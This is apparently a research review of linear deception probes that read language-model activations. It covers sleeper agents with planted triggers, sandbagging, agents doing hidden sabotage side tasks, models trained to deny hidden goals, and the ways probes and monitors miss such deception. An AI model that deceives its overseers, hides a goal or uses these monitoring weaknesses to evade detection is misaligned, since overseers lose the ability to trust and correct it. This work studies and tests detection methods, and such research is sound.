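# Can deception probes catch reasoning that a model recomputes rather than stores?

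## What a model computes, what it keeps, and what a probe reads

A deception probe is a small classifier that scores whether a language model is lying or intends to deceive. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, so it can return a score even when the text offers no clue. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Researchers hope to use these probes to audit models, monitor them in use, and investigate their behaviour after something goes wrong.

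To test the idea, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the model writes *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending, although nothing in the request gives the speaker's gender. When a user asks directly whether it takes them for a man or a woman, it falsely answers that it has no information about their gender. This denial reads much like the honest answer the model could give about the user's age or hair colour. Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 harmless control questions, then tested whether detectors, including two activation probes, could tell the false denials from the true ones.

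The text alone may not show whether a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models that both deny having a hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so only that model is lying, even though both make the same denial.

A false answer can be a lie, strategic deception or an honest error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes false, intending that person to believe it. People who build detectors often leave out the intention and require only that the speaker believe the statement is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use "strategic deception" to mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about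 some outcome. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) classes as inaccuracy, not dishonesty. The denial about gender is a lie if the model believes what it denies, and Cooney and colleagues took its written reasoning, which stated that the user was female, as evidence that it does.

### The forward pass

A transformer, the architecture behind current chat models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in large models. Each token position then has its own column of computation, which passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3).

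A layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms whatever the position now holds. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation that does not affect the picture:

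h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The running sum h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate and which does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, freeing space in the stream for the many others that use it.

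At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a different projection of the residual stream. It compares the current query with the keys at the current and all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current position. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box* that only attention moves information between tokens, since the MLP handles each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and appends it to the text. This completes one forward pass, and the next starts from the longer text.

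A layer can access only what earlier positions held as they entered that same layer. Layer 30 at the current position, for example, cannot read anything that earlier positions computed in layer 30 or above. So if a conclusion first forms in layer 50 at one token, layers 1 to 50 at the next token cannot use it. They must do without it or derive it again, unless the model has written the conclusion out, in which case it enters the first layer as input.

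Earlier columns do not change as the text grows, so the software saves their keys and values at each layer in a key-value cache. Later positions read from this cache, so the software does not have to run the earlier columns again.

### Four places where information can sit

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever training left in the model | Across all conversations, until someone retrains the model |
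| Activations at one position | What the model works out while processing one token | One forward pass at most; a later layer may cancel it sooner |
| Cached activations at earlier positions | Keys and values from every layer | As long as the software keeps that position in the cache |
| Written tokens | The user's text, the model's answers and any written reasoning | As long as the text stays in the context the model receives |

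The bakery model has something in each of them. Cooney and colleagues wrote instructions that described the hidden belief, collected the original model's answers under those instructions, had a second model lightly edit the answers, and trained on the edited answers with the instructions removed. The prompts no longer mention gender, so the belief has to come from the weights. At the position just before *allée*, something in the activations must favour the feminine ending, though it could be anything from "the user is a woman" to a mere preference for that spelling. Later positions can read it from the cache. When the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, that information is in the tokens, and anyone with access to the reasoning can read it.

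In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that only the tokens carry anything from one forward pass to the next. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard before each loss. They say the cache doesn't change this, because it contains only what the model would compute again, identically, from the same tokens. That is true of a model that keeps its whole context, but not once the software starts discarding old positions. DeLise and Cromelin limited the cache to 512 positions and tested whether models could still pick out a secret code after the code's own entry had been discarded. Just past that point, Mistral 7B chose correctly among four options in 97% of trials and the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B in 32%, where guessing gives 25%. Mistral's remaining cache entries still carried information about the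 code after the model had lost access to the code itself.

### What a linear probe computes

Most deception probes are linear, and a linear probe is one line of arithmetic:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token position, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and b is a single learned offset. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

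Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. Researchers collect activations from responses they have labelled deceptive or honest. A fixed S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts each score into a probability of deception, so a score of 0.7 becomes about 0.67. The fitting procedure leaves the model unchanged and adjusts w and b until the probabilities are as close to 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones as the data allow.

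AUROC and the false positive rate measure how well the probe works. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, three lies and four honest answers make twelve pairs, and if the lie scores higher in eleven of them, the AUROC is about 0.92. To work as a monitor, the probe also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of honest responses that score above that threshold.

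A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For the two models that deny the same goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.5% with their most elaborate probe, which at one threshold flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If those rates held for 100,000 answers that included 100 lies, the probe would catch 94 lies and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

### Decoding and use

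A good score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones. It doesn't show that the model uses the information that separates them, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction between available and causally used information as settled in the field. The residual stream holds a lot of information that never reaches the output. Barez and colleagues note that some of it is left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany deception rather than deception itself, such as a tone of voice or a favourite word.

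An experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows that a probe can recover a property that doesn't help a model with its task. The experimenters trained models to judge the logical relation between two sentences, using control data in which a given linguistic property could not help. They then probed the models for that property. The probes recovered it about as well as they did from models trained on the ordinary data.

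To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene on it: they change chosen activations and watch whether the behaviour changes. One such method, amnesic probing, removes the probe's own direction from the activations:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step w·h̃ is zero, so the probe returns the same score for every input. If the model's behaviour also changes, it depended on something along that direction. Activation patching instead copies information from one run into another. For example, one could run an ordinary translation model on a text whose speaker is plainly a woman, copy the component along w, and insert it into a run on a text whose speaker is a man. If *allé* then changed to *allée*, the model would be using the information the probe reads.

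Both methods can give misleading results. Erasing one concept can damage neighbouring concepts, and that damage can change the model's behaviour. Erasure can also leave behaviour unchanged because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere or reaches the same result by another path.

Low probe scores can be misread too, because a linear probe can fail when a property has a nonlinear form or when the probe reads the wrong layer or token. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers commonly take poor performance to mean that the property is absent from the representation.

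Barez and colleagues accept that a safety filter only needs to detect lying, and a by-product of lying would work as well as a cause for as long as it kept appearing alongside the lies. If the model uses the signal to produce lies, that gives some reason to expect the signal to keep appearing with them.

### Stored, recomputed and transient; explicit and tacit

Here, information is stored when the model works it out at one position and later positions use that result. A shopper who adds up the receipts once and writes the total on an envelope to consult later has stored the total. Information is recomputed when the model derives it again from the tokens each time it is needed, like a shopper who adds up the receipts again whenever somebody asks for the total. Information is transient when it is present in the activations at only a few layers or positions, like the digit carried in mental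 addition, which is forgotten once the next column is done.

A model has stored a result in this sense if a later position reads it from an earlier one instead of deriving it again from the words. This doesn't depend on whether the model has a key-value cache. If an operator discards the cache and reruns the whole text, the activations at position 40 come out the same, and a later position that took its answer from position 40 does so again. A probe could in principle read recomputed information too, since each new derivation passes through the model's activations.

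An explicit representation is an identifiable internal variable that stands for something and that other parts of the system use. A thermostat's set temperature is one, because the switch compares the room's temperature with it. A tacit representation is knowledge or a goal that shows in how the whole system behaves, with no internal variable that stands for it. For example, supermarket queues stay roughly equal in length because each shopper looks for a short one, though nobody keeps track of the balance. Smith and colleagues adopt the view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts what it does. On this view, an explicit representation might be enough for belief, but a system could believe something without one.

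How long information lasts, how many of the model's units carry it, and whether any variable represents it are separate questions. A variable can exist for three layers and be spread over thousands of units. The bakery model might have a single internal variable for the user's gender, or it might have many separate habits, one for French participles and another for awkward questions, that together produce the same behavior.

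A probe can work if deceptive and honest cases differ along one direction at the layer and position it reads, regardless of whether the information was stored, how many units carry it or whether it survives into the next layer. Catching lies other than those it was trained on requires much more. Smith and colleagues argue that it requires some consistent internal mechanism that is active whenever the model deceives, and they leave its existence as an empirical question. A model that recomputes its lie at each step could still have such a mechanism, active briefly each time. The difficulty would be reading it at the right moment, and there may be no such moment if the deception is tacit.

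## How deception probes are built and how well they score

Most recent work on deception probes builds on the design in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues trained logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then tested these probes on deceptive answers the model had written itself. Other researchers have since rebuilt the design, usually calling it the Apollo probe, on more than thirty models.

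### Building the probe

The training material is a list of short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Each statement appears as the model's reply under two system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). One prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "deceptive" in place of "honest". The experimenters insert the replies instead of having the model write them, so the two versions differ only in the system prompt.

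*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the recipe then drops the end of each reply because a probe that saw the whole sentence could learn to separate true statements from false ones. After "The blue whale is the", the reply could still continue with "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. It therefore trains on the state of a model that has been told to deceive but has not yet said anything false.

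For each remaining token, the experimenters record the residual stream at one layer, label it with the prompt it came from, and fit w and b by logistic regression. Natarajan and colleagues use every token except the last five, whereas Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words and train on the five tokens just before the cut. Cooney and colleagues try several layers and keep the one where the probe does best on a separate set of prompted lies.

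When the probe is in use, every token of a response gets its own score, and the score of the response is their mean. For a response of T tokens with scores s₁ to s_T:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Cooney and colleagues exclude any reasoning the model writes before its answer. To set the alarm threshold, they run the model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and choose the value that only 1% of responses exceed. That 1% rate applies to ordinary chat, and honest answers in a conversation about fraud or secrecy may exceed the threshold much more often.

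Apollo Research also trained a second probe on role-play scenarios in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie. It separated deceptive responses from honest ones well, but not from ordinary chat. A third probe read the activations after the experimenters had added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", and it separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly. A probe on sparse autoencoder features, which re-describe the activations as a large set of mostly inactive components, did somewhat worse on every test than the version that used the activations directly.

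### The scores on Llama-3.3-70B

In one test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. Another test looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) lists these scores among the attractions of linear probes, along with how little compute they need and that they require no change to the model.

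The reported detection rates were also high, at 96% or more with a 1% false positive rate. But when Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each Alpaca response and sets the threshold using those averages. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting the calculation lowered detection on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

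Since the responses and their scores stayed the same, the corrected threshold must have been higher. Short responses can produce such a gap. Suppose 98 responses of 300 tokens score low throughout and two responses of three tokens score high. Only 6 of the 29,406 tokens score high, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed falls among the low scores, yet 2% of the responses score well above it. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

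Apollo Research described several failures. The probe gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception. In some responses, individual token scores looked reasonable but their mean was on the wrong side of the threshold. The probe also flagged some plainly honest answers for no reason the researchers could find. It scored Alpaca responses far lower than honest responses from the deception tests, which suggested to the researchers that it partly detects text *about* deception.

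It is also unclear whether the tests all contain real deception. Smith and colleagues point out that the insider-trading prompt sets up an elaborate persona, which the model may treat as a request to play a dishonest character without misleading anyone. Detecting this role-play could still be useful, but it would be weak evidence that a probe can catch a model deceiving for its own purposes.

The recipe also works on other models, at least when they are instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested it on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, using trivia questions and 64 different prompts that induce lying. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The median was 0.84, and results ranged from 0.64 for a small Qwen model to 0.95 for several larger models. A probe that scored 0.84 and wrongly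 flagged exactly 1% of honest answers would catch about 69% of lies. Probes generally scored higher on more capable models.

### What activations add to the text

Apollo Research also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it whether Llama had been deceptive. Apollo's best probes did about as well as GPT-4o, even though the researchers had spent more effort refining the probes than refining the question they gave GPT-4o. The deception in these datasets is visible in the conversation or in Llama's written reasoning, so a careful reader could have caught most of it without the activations.

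Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim therefore proposed a different measure in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025). They take a monitor that reads only text, give the same monitor the probe's scores as well, and measure the improvement:

boost = performance with text and probe scores − performance with text alone

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes the boost that Parrack and colleagues found as weak, and as negative on the one dataset where the visible text settles whether a statement is true. When the text already contains the answer, a probe score can only repeat it or distract from it. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack and colleagues also found that Apollo-style probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

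A good probe can give only a weak boost when added to a text monitor. If the two each catch 90 lies out of 100 and miss the same ten, together they still catch 90. If their misses were independent, together they would catch about 99. The boost depends on whether the probe catches lies that the text monitor misses, and a test made up of readable lies contains few of those.

More recent results are better for probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on 152,980 transcripts and tested them on AI agents carrying out a hidden side task in two simulated work environments. The best probe AUROCs were 98.7% in SHADE-Arena and 98.0% in BashArena, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it can obscure large differences at a particular one. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless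 steps, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage by a large Qwen model than the text monitor did. The comparison doesn't fairly test the leading commercial models, because their providers blocked many of the requests.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probes with a simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had been truthful and measure how much probability it gave to admitting a lie over denying one. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, this method reached a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most elaborate probe. The text of the denials doesn't reveal the lie in those cases, so both methods detected something the text monitor could not. But the comparison gives little reason to prefer a probe to the model's output probabilities on that test.

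### A probe for planted triggers

A year before the Apollo probe, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported similarly high scores with an even simpler design. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave on a cue. One of Anthropic's models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

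The researchers gave this model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and used the "no" vector minus the "yes" vector as the probe's direction, without fitting a regression. They then projected the activations at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had written anything. The probe picked out prompts that would lead to bad code with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its two training examples mentioned neither code nor years.

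Anthropic's researchers found this surprising and checked the result. The method failed on the same base model without the planted trigger, as expected. But questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The scores were high because the model's activations differed greatly between prompts that would set off the bad behaviour and prompts that wouldn't. Among coding questions in the middle layers, this difference lay along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations varied most, so almost any sensible method would have found it. The researchers suggested that the training used to plant the trigger may have made the difference so prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have a similar one.

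Apollo Research later built a probe in this style, and it did poorly on their tests. Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving strategically or just carrying out a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the 99.3% is a score for detecting a trigger. The sleeper-agent experiment still shows that a linear probe can detect an upcoming behaviour from the prompt alone, provided that the model represents that behaviour strongly.

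### What the design assumes

The Apollo recipe works only if the signal is linear, is present at the chosen layer, lasts over enough tokens to survive averaging, and is the same in training and in use.

Linearity requires more of the model than it may seem to. Let a be 1 if the model asserts a sentence and 0 if it denies it, and let b be 1 if the model believes the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Lies are the two cases where a and b differ. Suppose the activations contained a and b along two directions and nothing else of relevance. A linear probe's score would be

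score = pa + qb + c

for some numbers p, q and c. The two lies would score p + c and q + c, which add up to p + q + 2c. The two honest cases would score p + q + c and c, which add up to the same amount. Both lies therefore cannot score above both honest answers, whatever p, q and c are. Knowing what the model believes and what it asserts is not enough for a linear probe. The model must also have compared the two, or have produced something else that accompanies the mismatch, and the result must lie along a direction of its own.

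In the cases tested so far, such a direction generally exists. For each of ten deception datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them, although a probe trained this way can also rely on quirks of the dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared linear probes with three designs that are more flexible. On SHADE-Arena, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the linear probe reached 0.89 and the two best designs 0.98. Those two also read many more tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

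Linearity has nothing to do with storage, since a linear signal can exist for only an instant.

The choice of layer matters because a probe will miss a signal that the model has not yet computed at that layer or that has already disappeared. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were hard to separate in the early layers, very easy to separate in the middle layers, and much harder again by the last. A probe at either end would have made the model look far less deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice among three layers explained only 2.7% of the variation in probe performance on one model and 5.8% on another, but probes at those three layers would all have missed a signal that appeared only briefly at other layers.

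This condition is about how long information lasts *within* a forward pass, so a model that worked out its lie from scratch at every token could meet it.

Averaging brings in duration across tokens. Because the probe is linear, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation, written h̄ here:

S = w·h̄ + b

Two responses with the same mean activation get the same score, even if one contains a short, strong signal and the other a long, faint one. If k of a response's T tokens score d higher than usual, the response's score rises by kd/T. For example, if four tokens in a 200-token response score 5 points higher, the mean rises by 0.1. If the mean scores of honest responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate lies about 0.7 above their average. The signal would have to last for 28 tokens to raise a typical response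 to that threshold. Some other ways of combining token scores preserve short signals much better.

Storing information is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high average probe score. If a model recomputed the signal at every one of the 200 tokens, the mean would be as high as if it had computed the signal once and reused it. A model could instead compute at token 40 that it is going to lie and store the result in the cache. The result would then appear in the residual stream of later tokens only where an attention head fetched it. If two later tokens needed it, only three of the 200 tokens would contribute signal to the average.

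The usual tests make a lasting signal more likely, because a system prompt tells the model to deceive and every token of the response can attend to that instruction. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation in their probes' performance, but at least two of the three datasets behind that figure come from models instructed to lie. A model like the one that conceals its user's gender learned to deceive from training, with no such instruction in its context. Its signal might be just as lasting, but the tests with prompted lies don't establish that.

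The last condition, that the signal be the same in training and in use, has caused the most trouble. The probe is trained on truncated statements that the model did not write, then applied to whole answers that it did. The Apollo-style probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, worse than chance, on another. With Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, while its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The remaining AUROC shows that the probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them well.

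Sameness doesn't depend on storage either, since a model could store its lies in a dozen unrelated forms.

### The practical case for probes

The best argument for probes is that researchers can build them without knowing how a model deceives. A regression on labelled examples finds whatever direction separates them. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogating people, which works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be more stressed. An interrogator can use stress as a sign of lying even though it isn't part of lying and a liar can be calm. A probe might similarly use a feature that responds to false statements, whoever makes them, or some trace of the extra computation needed to keep a story consistent. It can work from a consistent side effect of deception even if no variable in the model represents deception itself.

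How reliable a probe needs to be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that detects only a correlate of lying can satisfy the weak hope. For example, even a probe with a moderate AUROC can help an auditor decide which of a million transcripts to read first. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

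Probes also add very little computation, because they use activations that the model computes anyway. For a vector of 10,000 entries, a linear probe needs 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 70 billion. A second language model monitoring the same transcript can easily use as much compute as the model it monitors. Probes don't need written reasoning, which may be missing or may leave out what matters.

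Follow-up questions can also help with brief signals, because a developer who doesn't know at which token a model computes its lie can read the activations at its later answer instead. Cooney and colleagues trained such a probe on the model's yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?". On models trained to lie, its median balanced accuracy was 0.65, which is poor but better than the Apollo probe's 0.52. Hollinsworth and colleagues put a similar question after each step their agents took. The question can prompt the model to recompute whether it was honest at a position the developer has chosen, so the original computation doesn't need to have lasted.

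However, the answer can only reflect what the model works out in that context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When an enterprise customer asked about the hidden goal, their probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%. When a free user asked, the AUROC was 75%, and at a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is in its free-tier persona.

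## What a deception probe's score measures

The Bird Labs probe missed the denials to free users, and its low score fits two explanations. The model may have contained nothing for the probe to detect, or the probe may have learned to detect something that accompanied the lies in its training data but not these denials.

### When two labels fit the same data

Jayabahu built a game that separates these possibilities. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. To play well, the model must tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a single letter in a code that changes on every trial, so predicting the letter does not improve a probe's score.

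| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is honest. The last two columns are identical in those rows, so the regression gets the same activations and labels, and returns the same w and b, whether the researcher means the labels as "the true bit" or "the answer the model is supposed to give". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials cannot show which of the two it measures.

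On rival trials the two columns are opposites, which ties the two AUROCs together. Both compare the same pairs of trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0. A probe for the true bit should score the first higher, and a probe for the prescribed answer the second. Every success under one label is a failure under the other, and a tie counts as half of each, so:

AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

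For example, suppose the trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and the trials with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, with rewards for honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Anyone who took the first probe for a truth probe could have wrongly concluded that the training had taught the model to hide the truth.

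The mixed-fitted probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the bit was still linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The mixed-fitted probe is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, since the cosine between their directions at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59 in four reward-trained models, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the reverse. In the models where the ally-fitted probe failed this way, it had usually read the true bit perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones.

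The reversal doesn't always happen. A Llama model and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on the ally case still predicted the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 for Llama and 0.969 for Mistral.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts or training stages often fit a new probe for each one, which can create differences that aren't in the model's activations. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. A probe fitted on ally trials under one version and applied unchanged to the other fourteen had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000.

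With one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes read identical activations, so the whole difference came from the fitting. A researcher who saw only the refitted probe's scores might have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

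### When the model has to work out the truth

The main weakness of these experiments is that the prompt states the secret bit. Attention could carry a copy of it to the position where the model answers, and the probe might be reading that copy.

Jayabahu therefore also tried a version in which the model must infer the bit. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the numbers, so neither the rule nor the position of the larger number gives away the answer by itself. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for an inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. This delay is evidence against simple copying, and it shows that a linear probe can read a result the model works out partway through a forward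 pass.

The models played this version badly. In one run, the instructed Gemma lied on only about 55% of rival trials and answered about 73% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed. In the instructed Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe dropped to 0.374 at one late layer, far from the near-total reversal in the simpler game.

Freezing a probe didn't guarantee a sound comparison here either. Jayabahu applied mixed-fitted directions from the game with the stated bit to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

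To test whether the readable bit affected behaviour, Jayabahu also added the mixed-fitted direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations while the model answered rivals in the original game. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the ally-fitted direction changed the answers far more than the mixed-fitted one, although it predicted the truth less accurately. These interventions pushed every trial the same way, so a change in answers could reflect either the model's use of the truth or a general bias towards one answer.

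### The same confusion in published probes

The Apollo recipe labels its training examples by instruction, which allows a similar confusion, because a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of deception. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that gave no value for the bit, so none could be a lie about it. Probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested published probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. But a probe could do this by recognising the character's system prompt. The experimenters therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt, which removed that clue.

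Another test makes truth conflict with obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Probe | Different system prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
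| Apollo recipe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the last test, and the exception ranked answers in reverse on other tests. The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt orders a false answer, so that the true answer differs from the obedient one, much as in Jayabahu's mixed fitting. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

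Removing a probe's known confusions may leave others. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Critics raised this kind of objection well before these experiments. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a classifier on labelled true and false statements, while Burns and colleagues had searched for a truth direction without labels. Both methods generalised poorly in these tests, which Levinstein and Herrmann also describe in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the classifier even misjudged negated versions of statements it was trained on.

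Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. For example, in a list of true and false statements about textbook facts, the true ones are also widely believed and often printed, so a direction that tracks popularity could separate them from the false ones as well as a direction that tracks truth.

Jayabahu describes two later studies that offer a partial reply. Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes truth with a component that depends on negation, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Mallen and colleagues found that same year that probes fitted on truthful contexts usually recover the model's knowledge from its middle layers. These results address the failure on negation but not the general objection. The third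 probe in the table was trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and its score still tracked obedience rather than truth.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Training a probe on contexts where the model's behaviour doesn't match the truth may help, but the probe could still fail in contexts that the training data lack. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe ranked non-factual answers above factual ones.

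They refitted the probe with opposite-day examples in the training data, so that it had to track factuality whether or not the model was answering in reverse. Then they replayed longer conversations and measured the probe's margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for a question q followed by an answer, where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. The sum runs over all the questions. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers as more factual overall.

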